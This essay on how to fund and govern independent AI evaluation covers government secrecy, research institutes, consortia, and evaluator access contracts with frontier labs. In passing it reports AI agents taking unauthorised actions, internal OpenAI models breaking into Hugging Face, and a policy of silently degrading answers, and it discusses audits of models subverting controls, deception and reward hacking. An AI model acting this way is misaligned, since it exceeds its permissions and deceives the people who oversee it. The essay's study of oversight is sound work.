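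The White House has also taken closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the change would bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. That could make ministers and advisers more likely to act on test results, but it also gives them more chances to soften the results before anyone else hears of them.

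The government has refused to publish even the rules for its new tests. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for them in September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses, without any disclosed legal basis, which companies can release their products. The two sides reached an agreement the same month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

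*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known website Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the refusal. It summarises a government letter that Protect Democracy posted. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One is the seven-page framework itself, and another is a draft executive order that the government cited as its record on legal authority. The other 28 name the partners cleared to use models early. The government's reasons included national security, confidential business information and legal privilege.

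Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful model would help anyone trying to steal it, and a detailed report on how a chatbot helped with a nerve agent could be dangerous. But at least part of the seven-page set of rules is probably safe to publish. Companies have seen more than the public has. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that staff from the chip maker Nvidia took part in meetings about the framework.

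Political pressure on public scientists often affects their wording and their audience more than their data. In 2005 and 2006, NASA's press officers tried to control what the climate scientist James Hansen told journalists. The agency's inspector general later found that the press office had played down climate science in its public statements, while NASA's scientists had continued to publish in journals. Hansen was famous enough to go to the newspapers, which few junior researchers could do.

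NASA staff faced a pettier kind of pressure in October 2026, when senior officials pushed them to replace "artificial intelligence" with the president's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). Scientists who can't choose what to call their subject may reasonably wonder how much they can safely write about it, even though the new name doesn't falsify any results.

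### Scientists who govern themselves

The Max Planck Society has more than 80 institutes, which study subjects ranging from black holes to private law. Germany's federal and state governments jointly fund its block grant of roughly €2 billion a year.

The Max Planck Society builds each department around a scientist. A committee looks for an outstanding researcher, consults outside experts and offers the researcher a directorship, usually until retirement. Directors get staff, equipment and an annual budget, and decide for themselves what to study. When a director retires, the Society can close the department or give the post to someone in a different field. Boards of outside scientists, many from abroad, visit every few years and report on the quality of the work. After a bad report, a director may lose resources but rarely the post.

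German researchers also have constitutional protection, because Article 5 of the Basic Law, adopted in 1949, guarantees freedom of research. The Society's history shows why a charter alone may not be enough. Its predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, also governed itself, but it complied when the Nazi government demanded that it dismiss Jewish scientists in 1933.

Constitutional protection has limits even now. In February 2024 the Max Planck Society ended its relationship with Ghassan Hage, a visiting anthropologist, after a newspaper reported his social media posts about Israel. The Society considered the posts incompatible with its values, and Hage rejected the accusation of antisemitism. The dispute was about political speech, not a research finding, and Hage lacked a director's job security. Still, a publicly funded institution may be quick to distance itself from a controversial researcher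 on a temporary contract.

### What long grants do for new ideas

A scientist with a short grant has good reason to avoid risky ideas. Suppose a new way of testing AI agents has a one in three chance of working, and it takes three years to find out. A team that must succeed within three years to get its grant renewed has a two in three chance of closing. A team with nine years can try three such ideas in turn, and the chance that at least one works is

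1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent. If every team has a short grant, most of them will sensibly choose methods that they already know will produce a paper.

The best-known test of this idea comes from American biology. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, supported scientists for five years at a time (the term is now seven) and let them change direction. It was lenient at the first review and gave anyone it dropped money to wind down gradually. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, usually gave three- to five-year grants for projects that applicants had described in advance, and was less forgiving of failure.

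*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tracks how the work of 73 scientists changed after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them between 1993 and 1995. It compares them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but were funded mainly by NIH grants, giving more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the Howard Hughes group.

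After their appointment, the Howard Hughes scientists published about 39 percent more articles than expected from the comparison, and about 96 percent more articles that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. If a comparison group published 100 articles, five of them in the top 1 percent, a similar Howard Hughes group would publish about 139, with nearly ten in the top 1 percent. The share of top articles would rise from 5 to about 7 percent, so the higher output explains only about half of the increase in top articles.

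The Howard Hughes scientists also had about 35 percent more failures, meaning articles that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the articles' age. This is roughly in line with their higher output, so the share of failures hardly changed. But if the charity had merely picked people who were getting better anyway, failures should have become rarer. The keywords on their articles also moved further from their previous subjects, which suggests that they were exploring.

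The study can't fully separate the effect of the grant from the ability of the people who received it. The Howard Hughes selectors interviewed candidates and may have noticed promise that didn't yet show in a publication record. The charity also provided generous funding and prestige, so the long horizon was not the only difference. Citations measure attention, which is a poor guide to whether a finding is true.

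The result supports long grants at an AI institute, without penalties for early failure. It is weaker evidence for the Max Planck model, because Howard Hughes scientists were reviewed every five years and could lose their funding. A founder could adapt the Howard Hughes arrangement with terms of seven to ten years, a lenient first review and two years' notice before funding ends.

### The cost of leaving directors alone

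A Max Planck institute with five directors who each serve 25 years will appoint a new one every five years on average, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. Directors can change their own subject whenever they like, so the institute's research can change between appointments. But if none of them takes rival ideas about AI seriously, the institute may not pursue those ideas until a director retires.

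Directors also have great power over junior staff, whose contracts, equipment and references may all depend on one person. The job security that protects directors from an angry minister also makes it slow and difficult to remove a bad director. In 2018 a director at the Society's institute for brain research in Leipzig resigned after colleagues accused her of several years of bullying. The US government can at least replace the contractor that runs a national laboratory, as the Department of Energy did at Brookhaven in 1997 after a leak of radioactive tritium.

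A block grant does not keep companies away either. In 2016 the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart, the state of Baden-Württemberg and several companies launched Cyber Valley, a partnership for AI research. Its corporate partners have included BMW, Bosch and Amazon. Amazon opened a research centre near the institute in Tübingen, and two of the institute's directors took part-time roles with the company.

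In 2018 students occupied a lecture hall in Tübingen to protest against Cyber Valley's ties to Amazon and arms makers. The partnership later set up a public advisory board to consider the social effects of projects seeking money from its research fund. The protesters did not show that any company had altered a finding. But Amazon has since invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a director with an Amazon post would now have a conflict of interest when judging Anthropic's models or those of its competitors. The institute didn't need Amazon's money to survive, but its scientists had other reasons to work with the company, such as data, computing power and contact with its engineers. A block grant does little to weaken those incentives.

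### Getting hold of a frontier model

The two ways of spending public money have nearly opposite strengths.

| Host | Honest findings | Rival ideas | Access to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Good on technical questions, poor when a result embarrasses the agency that pays | The government can fund competing laboratories, but it sets the question for all of them | Good if the government arranges it, though results may stay secret |
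| Government AI institute | Depends on ministers; Britain's has published bad news about named models, and America's had to pause its reports | Narrow, because security comes first | The best of the three, as long as companies agree |
| Max Planck institute | Good, because directors don't need permission to publish | Wide across the Society, narrow within one institute | Little better than a university's |

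The German constitution can stop ministers from choosing a Max Planck director's research topic, but it doesn't require companies in California to give the institute access to their models. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and a director could serve as one of those experts. But the Commission would choose the experts and decide when to evaluate a model, so a director who took part would give up some of the freedom that makes the institute valuable.

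European institutes have the added problem that the leading companies are American. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence research institute RUSI, the company suspended access for everyone because it could not easily separate foreign users from the rest. It is also uncertain whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

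Even Britain's institute could lose its access. In July, researchers told members of Parliament that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*, 2026). A British law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but a company under orders from the US government might have to stop selling there instead.

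A government institute could share some of its access with independent scientists. Britain's institute already awards research grants, and it could also invite university or Max Planck researchers to work on its premises for a year on questions they choose. The companies would have to agree, and the visitors would need a written right to publish after a short check for dangerous details. Without that right, the visitors would be less free to publish than they are now, despite having more access.

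Scientists who can't get such terms can still study models that anyone may download. In July, the American centre assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable of these when it was released. A Max Planck director could keep a copy for ten years, examine its inner workings and publish every fault, and neither the developer nor a government could take the copy back. Some of those faults will also exist in the strongest American models, but researchers would need access to those models to find out which faults they share.

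## Consortia and the survival of rival lines of research

Any kind of institution can fail to protect the research it hosts. A minister can pause an institute's reports, a company can close a safety team, and a Max Planck director can ignore a rival idea until retirement. A federation limits the damage because its members cooperate but keep their own staff, budgets and right to publish.

### What several institutes can do that one cannot

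Members of a federation can repeat each other's work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI companies run, describes how outsiders who rerun a lab's safety test with the same prompts and scoring may find mistakes in it or discover that a small change of wording alters the result. They need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the procedure, which a lab may consider too sensitive to share. A federation can at least require its members to keep such records and share them.

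A federation can also survive the capture of one member. Suppose a funder has a one in five chance each year of making an institute drop an awkward line of research. If five institutes pursue that line with five unrelated funders, the chance that all five drop it in the same year is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all depend on one funder who treats them alike, the chance is still one in five.

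Expensive equipment is easier to share than to duplicate. Eight institutes that can each afford 1,000 chips could pool them and take turns, each using all 8,000 for six and a half weeks a year. None would get more computing in total, but each could run an experiment that needs 8,000 chips at once.

### Companies, governments and medical reviewers

How well a consortium protects unwelcome findings depends on who votes, who pays and what a dissenting member may publish.

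Companies control the Frontier Model Forum, an American non-profit set up in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each must promise at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Their representatives make up the board and their fees fund the work, according to *Our mission*. In an earlier version of that page, the Forum also promised an advisory board of leaders from across the field, but the current version doesn't mention one. The Forum's public rules don't include voting procedures for the board or a right to publish a dissent. A member company can still disagree on its own website, but the Forum's researchers are in a weaker position because the companies they might criticise control their board.

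The Forum does not lobby, and it gives competitors a place to exchange information about dangerous abilities and security threats. But it is unlikely to ask much more of its members than the least willing one will accept. Its report on outside testing mostly describes what the companies already do or are considering. The report sets no standard and leaves each developer to decide when to invite outsiders and how thoroughly they may test.

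Governments run the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are public bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, each funded by its own government. The network publishes what its members agree on and has not announced a voting system. It released its first list of agreed practices in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which accompanied the release, added that the American centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

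Getting ten governments to agree narrows what their guidance covers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, its first full guidance document, deals with tests that a program can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It would not cover the British institute's finding that agents took unauthorised actions. The network may cover some of these subjects later. Common scoring rules are still useful because they make it easier to find out why two governments got different results from testing the same model.

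Members can also publish separately. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists separate papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French members. The Canadian paper argues that evaluators should share as much as possible about their tests and withhold only dangerous details. A member can therefore go further than the consensus, provided its government doesn't object.

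Cochrane, the medical network behind the largest review of sponsorship in drug research, has much stricter rules about money. Its June 2025 conflict of interest policy bars its groups from taking money from companies with a financial interest in the subjects they review, and bars the groups' staff from working for drug or device makers. Staff and core volunteers publish a declaration of interests every year. The governing board, partly elected by Cochrane's members, can remove people from their roles and strike a group off the register.

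Cochrane requires the first and last authors of a review, and at least two-thirds of the whole team, to have no relevant financial conflicts. The threshold for the team used to be more than half. Authors usually only have to declare other interests, such as strong public opinions on the subject. A similar rule for AI research would cover money from the labs, but not money from a foundation that owns shares in them.

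Cochrane's record on dissent is less reassuring. In July 2018 Peter Gøtzsche, who ran its Nordic centre and sat on its board, co-wrote an article arguing that Cochrane's review of HPV vaccines had missed nearly half of the eligible trials. In September the board voted six to five to expel him, and four other members resigned in protest. Cochrane said it expelled him for his behaviour, not his scientific views, and his disputes with its leaders long predated the article. Still, other researchers in the network might well have concluded that criticising a Cochrane review was risky. A federation's charter should explicitly allow members to publish criticism of each other's work, and an outside panel should decide expulsions.

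Non-commercial funding didn't make Cochrane's groups secure either. Many were in Britain and relied on the same public funder, which stopped supporting them in 2023. Many of these groups then closed or merged.

### When researchers agree too soon

Researchers can abandon a line of research without any pressure from a sponsor. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Four doctors must choose between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two doctors try it.

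Both of them get a discouraging result. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so this double bad luck will happen 16 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each discouraging result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. If the doctors share their results, the odds for the most hopeful of them become

(0.66 ÷ 0.34) × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.86

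which is a credence of 0.46. The other three are now even more doubtful. All four go back to the old treatment, and because using it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most hopeful doctor had seen only her own result, her credence would have been 0.56 and she would have tried again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours found the truth more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else. They also took much longer, because accurate results spread as slowly as misleading ones.

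This result depends heavily on how hard the problem is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) points out that Zollman's two treatments worked 50 percent and 50.1 percent of the time. With a gap that small, even a study of 1,000 patients will show a success rate below 50 percent for the better treatment about 46 times in 100. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better treatment's success rate to 51 percent, the advantage of limited communication shrank to about two percentage points. At 53 percent, where a study of that size misleads only about three times in 100, the advantage had effectively disappeared. It was greatest with few researchers and small studies. Since scientists seldom know how hard their problem is, Rosenstock and colleagues think telling them to communicate less would be bad advice.

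They do accept that a field benefits if different opinions survive for a while. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of the models and experiments since then, also finds that variety helps on difficult problems and hardly matters on easy ones. In several laboratory experiments, groups sometimes solved difficult search problems better when their members saw less of each other's work. But individuals tend to explore too little, because whoever tries an unpromising option will probably do worse themselves, while the whole group gains from what they learn.

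Secrecy is therefore a poor way to preserve rival lines of research. The doctors went wrong because they all stopped testing the new treatment, and a funder could have prevented that by paying one of them to continue. A federation can share all its data immediately and still reserve money for unpopular methods. If two early studies suggest that reading a model's written reasoning catches more misbehaviour than examining its inner workings, one member should have the budget to keep examining the inner workings for several years.

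Evaluators should also be careful about sharing verdicts without the evidence behind them. Zollman's review gives an example in which people each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you are fourth, you have drawn two blue and one red, and the first three people have all said red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your marbles and theirs together include at least as many reds as blues, and the other two announcements tip you towards red. You say red, and so will everyone after you, even if most of the marbles they draw are blue. Members that test the same model should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, and then publish them with the data.

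### What happened when research mice became cheaper

Zollman's models are about sharing results. Sharing tools is different because it lets people start work they could not otherwise have done, and the best evidence for this comes from mouse research.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice have a gene that researchers can switch on or off in a chosen tissue. DuPont demanded expensive licences, even from academics, and claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that let non-profit researchers get the mice through the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, under a simple, free licence.

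In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment. They tracked citations until 2006 to 2,171 articles that had each introduced a new mouse, assuming that scientists who use a mouse usually cite the article that introduced it. The agreements covered 130 of these mice, and the other 2,041 were made with methods that DuPont did not control. They then compared how citations changed for the two groups, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all mouse research equally.

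| Citations to the newly freed mice | Change relative to other mice |
|---|---|
| All citations per year | +30% |
| From senior authors who had not cited that mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13%, possibly chance |
| New keywords in the citing articles | +26% |
| Keywords that earlier citing articles had used | −7%, possibly chance |

New people did most of the additional work, and they took it in new directions. The increase grew from 22 percent in the early years to 43 percent later. The version published in 2016 adds that scientists did not create fewer new mice, as they might have if weaker control over an invention had discouraged them.

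The exact figures are less certain. Only 28 of the freed mice were Cre-lox mice, and a citation is an imperfect sign of use. In a lecture, *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) repeated the main estimates along with a stricter test that allowed the freed mice to follow their own trend. In that test, the immediate increase in citations was smaller, at about 15 percent, followed by growth of about 5 percent a year.

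The limits on access to the two kinds of mice resemble those on frontier models. Before the agreement, researchers could hardly get Cre-lox mice, much as outsiders can't get an unreleased model. They could get Onco mice but risked breaking DuPont's terms, like someone who tests a chatbot whose terms of service forbid it. After the agreement, citations rose by 47 percent for Cre-lox mice and 27 percent for Onco mice. The increase for Onco mice suggests that legal permission to test models already on sale would be worth having even if the labs refused access to anything else.

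It also mattered that one powerful public funder negotiated the same terms for every academic, including people who had never thought of using the mice. A federation could likewise ask a lab for one licence that covers all the federation's members and any qualified newcomer. But an AI company can close an account or retire a model at any time, whereas a laboratory that has bred a colony of mice can keep it going.

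### Evaluators who think alike

Several institutes are not much better than one if they all make the same mistakes. Bak-Coleman's map of the AI Evaluator Forum showed how funders and staff connect supposedly separate organisations. A shared outlook could matter even more. If most evaluators entered the field because they feared catastrophe, they may all test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, while few test whether it gives dangerous advice about prescriptions. They may also interpret ambiguous results the same way.

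Shared tools can add to the problem. In its guidance, the international network suggests that evaluators begin by surveying public tests, many of which are ready to run in software such as Britain's Inspect. This saves money and makes results easier to compare, but an error in a popular test or program will affect everybody who uses it. The network also warns that automatic grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. The researchers who counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths also used a convenient measure that much of their field had adopted.

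Evaluators can reply that the overlap is unavoidable because so few people can do the work. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Someone testing for biological risks, for example, has to understand both AI models and biology. The Forum's members might benefit from making outside testing sound difficult, but even Britain's well-funded institute hired its senior scientists from the labs.

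A shortage of skilled people explains shared staff better than it explains shared funders. The shortage also results partly from restricted access, since people can't become good at testing frontier models without using them. After the mouse agreements, many scientists began working with mice they had shown no previous interest in. Wider access to frontier models might similarly attract statisticians, hospital safety officers and bank fraud investigators, who would bring different ideas about what can go wrong.

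A federation could then use the disagreement by giving the same model to one team that expects serious danger and one that doubts it, and having both write down in advance what result would change their minds. If they reach the same answer, readers have much more reason to believe it than if two like-minded teams had agreed. But the teams need to trust each other's data. Zollman's review describes models of communities in which people come to distrust anyone outside their own group, then split into camps that stop learning from each other.

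### A commons with its own computers

Some researchers want to reduce their dependence on the labs by building shared facilities. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), proposes a "research commons" in which scientists from many institutions would have top models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks, so he has business interests in the field, but his main example is fair. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after criticism. A researcher wrongly flagged under the policy could have unknowingly published results about a deliberately weakened model.

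Konwinski accepts that a commons would have less money than the largest labs, and hopes that scarcity would lead its scientists to methods the labs have overlooked. That could happen, but a shortage of chips may also make a committee cautious. If one panel allocates all the computing time, everyone with a rival idea has to persuade the same few people. The federation could avoid this by giving each member a fixed share to use as it likes and allocating only the rest by competition. With eight members and 80 percent of the time reserved, each would control a tenth of the total, and researchers whose proposal the central panel rejected could still apply to any of the eight members.

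It also matters who supplies the computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a shared national AI resource in 2024, and its partners include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared computing resource for studying the labs should own its core machines, or rent them under a long contract from a company that doesn't develop frontier models. It should use donated computing time only for work that could stop without much harm.

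### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that uncertainty about this law may deter labs from joint safety work that the courts would probably allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

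The hardest case is a joint pause, in which several labs agree to stop developing a type of model once it shows a dangerous ability. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. An existing statute on joint research limits damages for registered projects to actual losses instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable safety measures, or to copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The government could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that it withdrew in December 2024.

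The legal suspicion is also well founded. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt. AI labs could similarly use a safety consortium to agree to admit only evaluators that none of them objects to, or not to compete on safety. Any exemption should therefore cover exchanges of test results and accident reports, but not agreements about which outsiders get access or which research to abandon.

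A federation of independent institutes faces less antitrust risk, because its members don't sell competing models. But non-profit status is not a complete defence. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and MIT over an agreement on how much financial aid to offer students. Institutes that want to agree to refuse any access contract that lets a lab block publication should first ask the department for a business review, in which it states whether it would object to the agreement.

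## Outside evaluators: terms of access and the right to publish

Before several institutes can agree on which access contracts to refuse, they need to know what a good one contains. Unless a law requires access, outsiders need a frontier lab's permission to examine its unreleased models or internal records. The labs gave that permission more freely in 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun getting employee-like access in October. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models work against their developers, and Goodfire is a company that makes tools for examining the inner workings of models.

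The terms have improved a great deal in a year. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One contract required the tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contract's terms and all the tester's work were confidential, so if OpenAI blocked a report, the tester had no clear right to tell anyone. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it had allowed several to be published, including METR's on GPT-5. But the clause did not limit OpenAI's veto to those grounds.

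### What evaluators asked for and what they got

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and have editorial control. Each company should host evaluators from several organisations with different views and expertise. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak freely to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

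Three of the 2026 arrangements are public in enough detail to compare with this letter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines its agreement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms. For METR, the team size comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the publication terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

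| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with no announced end | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, by Anthropic's description | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected internal tests |
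| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Trade secrets and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can still reveal | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How the removals affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

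### Scope, access and the choice of questions

The scope of a contract limits what evaluators can discover. Apollo will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls and that such behaviour would be detectable. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives scores for its performance on tasks. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and reward hacking. These are sensible priorities after agents broke into Hugging Face, but they all concern models that misbehave during training or inside the company. A team that wanted to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about prescriptions would need a different contract.

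Whoever words the question also has some influence over the answer. Apollo's four claims are ones OpenAI would like to be able to make, and a narrow claim can be true even when a slightly broader one is false. METR has more freedom, because it can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of only checking the company's. An institute could also ask to reserve a fifth of its time for questions its staff choose after they arrive and see what the company has. For a team of six over four months, this would be about 20 weeks of one person's work.

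Critics have focused on access. Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its terms fall short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

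Refusals can damage an investigation. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face break-in, they could not question the model involved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that the company grant every request unless it has a specific reason not to, and that it tell the evaluators the reason. Transluce has an arrangement with OpenAI that is nearly as useful. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests, but Transluce will publish the requests and OpenAI's refusals, which makes it awkward for a company with nothing to hide to keep refusing the same request.

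Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. The contract should require the company to explain each rejection in writing and let the evaluator publish how many people it rejected.

### What employees say

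Employees can tell evaluators where to look. But under Apollo's terms, OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance; if any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with bad news about a manager might well keep quiet.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a system for monitoring agents was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it has no access to those logs and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

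The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and publishing rumours would be unfair. But journalists and accident investigators deal with this problem by looking for a second witness. A contract could let evaluators publish what two employees with direct knowledge independently told them, provided the report labels it as testimony and includes the company's reply. The company could then no longer veto evidence that only its staff can supply.

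### Redaction

A redaction right is a company's contractual power to remove certain information from a report before publication. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the best test of such a right so far. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

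Anthropic doesn't seem to have used this right to block unwelcome conclusions. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Despite the missing evidence, the November assessment raised concern in the field, according to NPR, about how close companies are to letting AI build its own successors, and some people have called for new regulation.

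However, readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure what it showed as a whole. Redaction does the most harm in cases like this, because another expert who saw the same evidence might reasonably disagree with METR.

Apollo's clause is stronger on paper, since OpenAI may not remove something simply because it is unfavourable, but a company can usually find another reason. If a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 planted attacks, the lab could argue that publishing the figure would encourage attackers, and it might be partly right. The report would then mention "significant weaknesses", and readers could not tell whether the system had missed 30 attacks or three. An institute should therefore negotiate a list of things the company can never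 remove, such as the overall conclusion, the evaluators' confidence in it, the number of serious failures and the access the company refused. For everything else, both sides could accept a referee with a security clearance who sees the full report.

The most restrictive term in the three agreements bars Transluce from publishing its results about internal-only models. OpenAI's internal models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Under the same restriction, METR and Redwood could have published nothing about those models while the models remained internal. The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will receive Transluce's full findings, but legislators and customers will not.

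### Deadlines and the board

A company can also weaken a finding by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they reveal it, and evaluators should do the same when they find a way past a lab's safeguards. Attackers can't use a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, so evaluators don't have the same reason to delay publishing it.

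Delays matter because the models change quickly. METR's judgement about the early warning threshold covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but appeared nearly four months later. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The contract should also specify what happens if the company doesn't answer. For example, the company could have 14 days to request removals, after which the evaluator may publish, with up to 90 days for specific security flaws.

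If the evaluators and the company's staff disagree, somebody above them has to decide. Transluce can take disputes about access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, or it can approach the committee directly. This is close to what the September letter asked for. It works well when managers are keeping bad news from the board, but is less useful if the board itself would prefer silence, which it might because the foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take serious unresolved problems to a government body.

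### Payment and renewal

OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all its outside testers payment that never depended on the results, and some declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot beyond computing, equipment and desks. A ban on payment by results is necessary but offers limited protection, because an evaluator that needs a company's fee next year still has a reason to please that company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses a common fund that would separate those who pay from those who evaluate.

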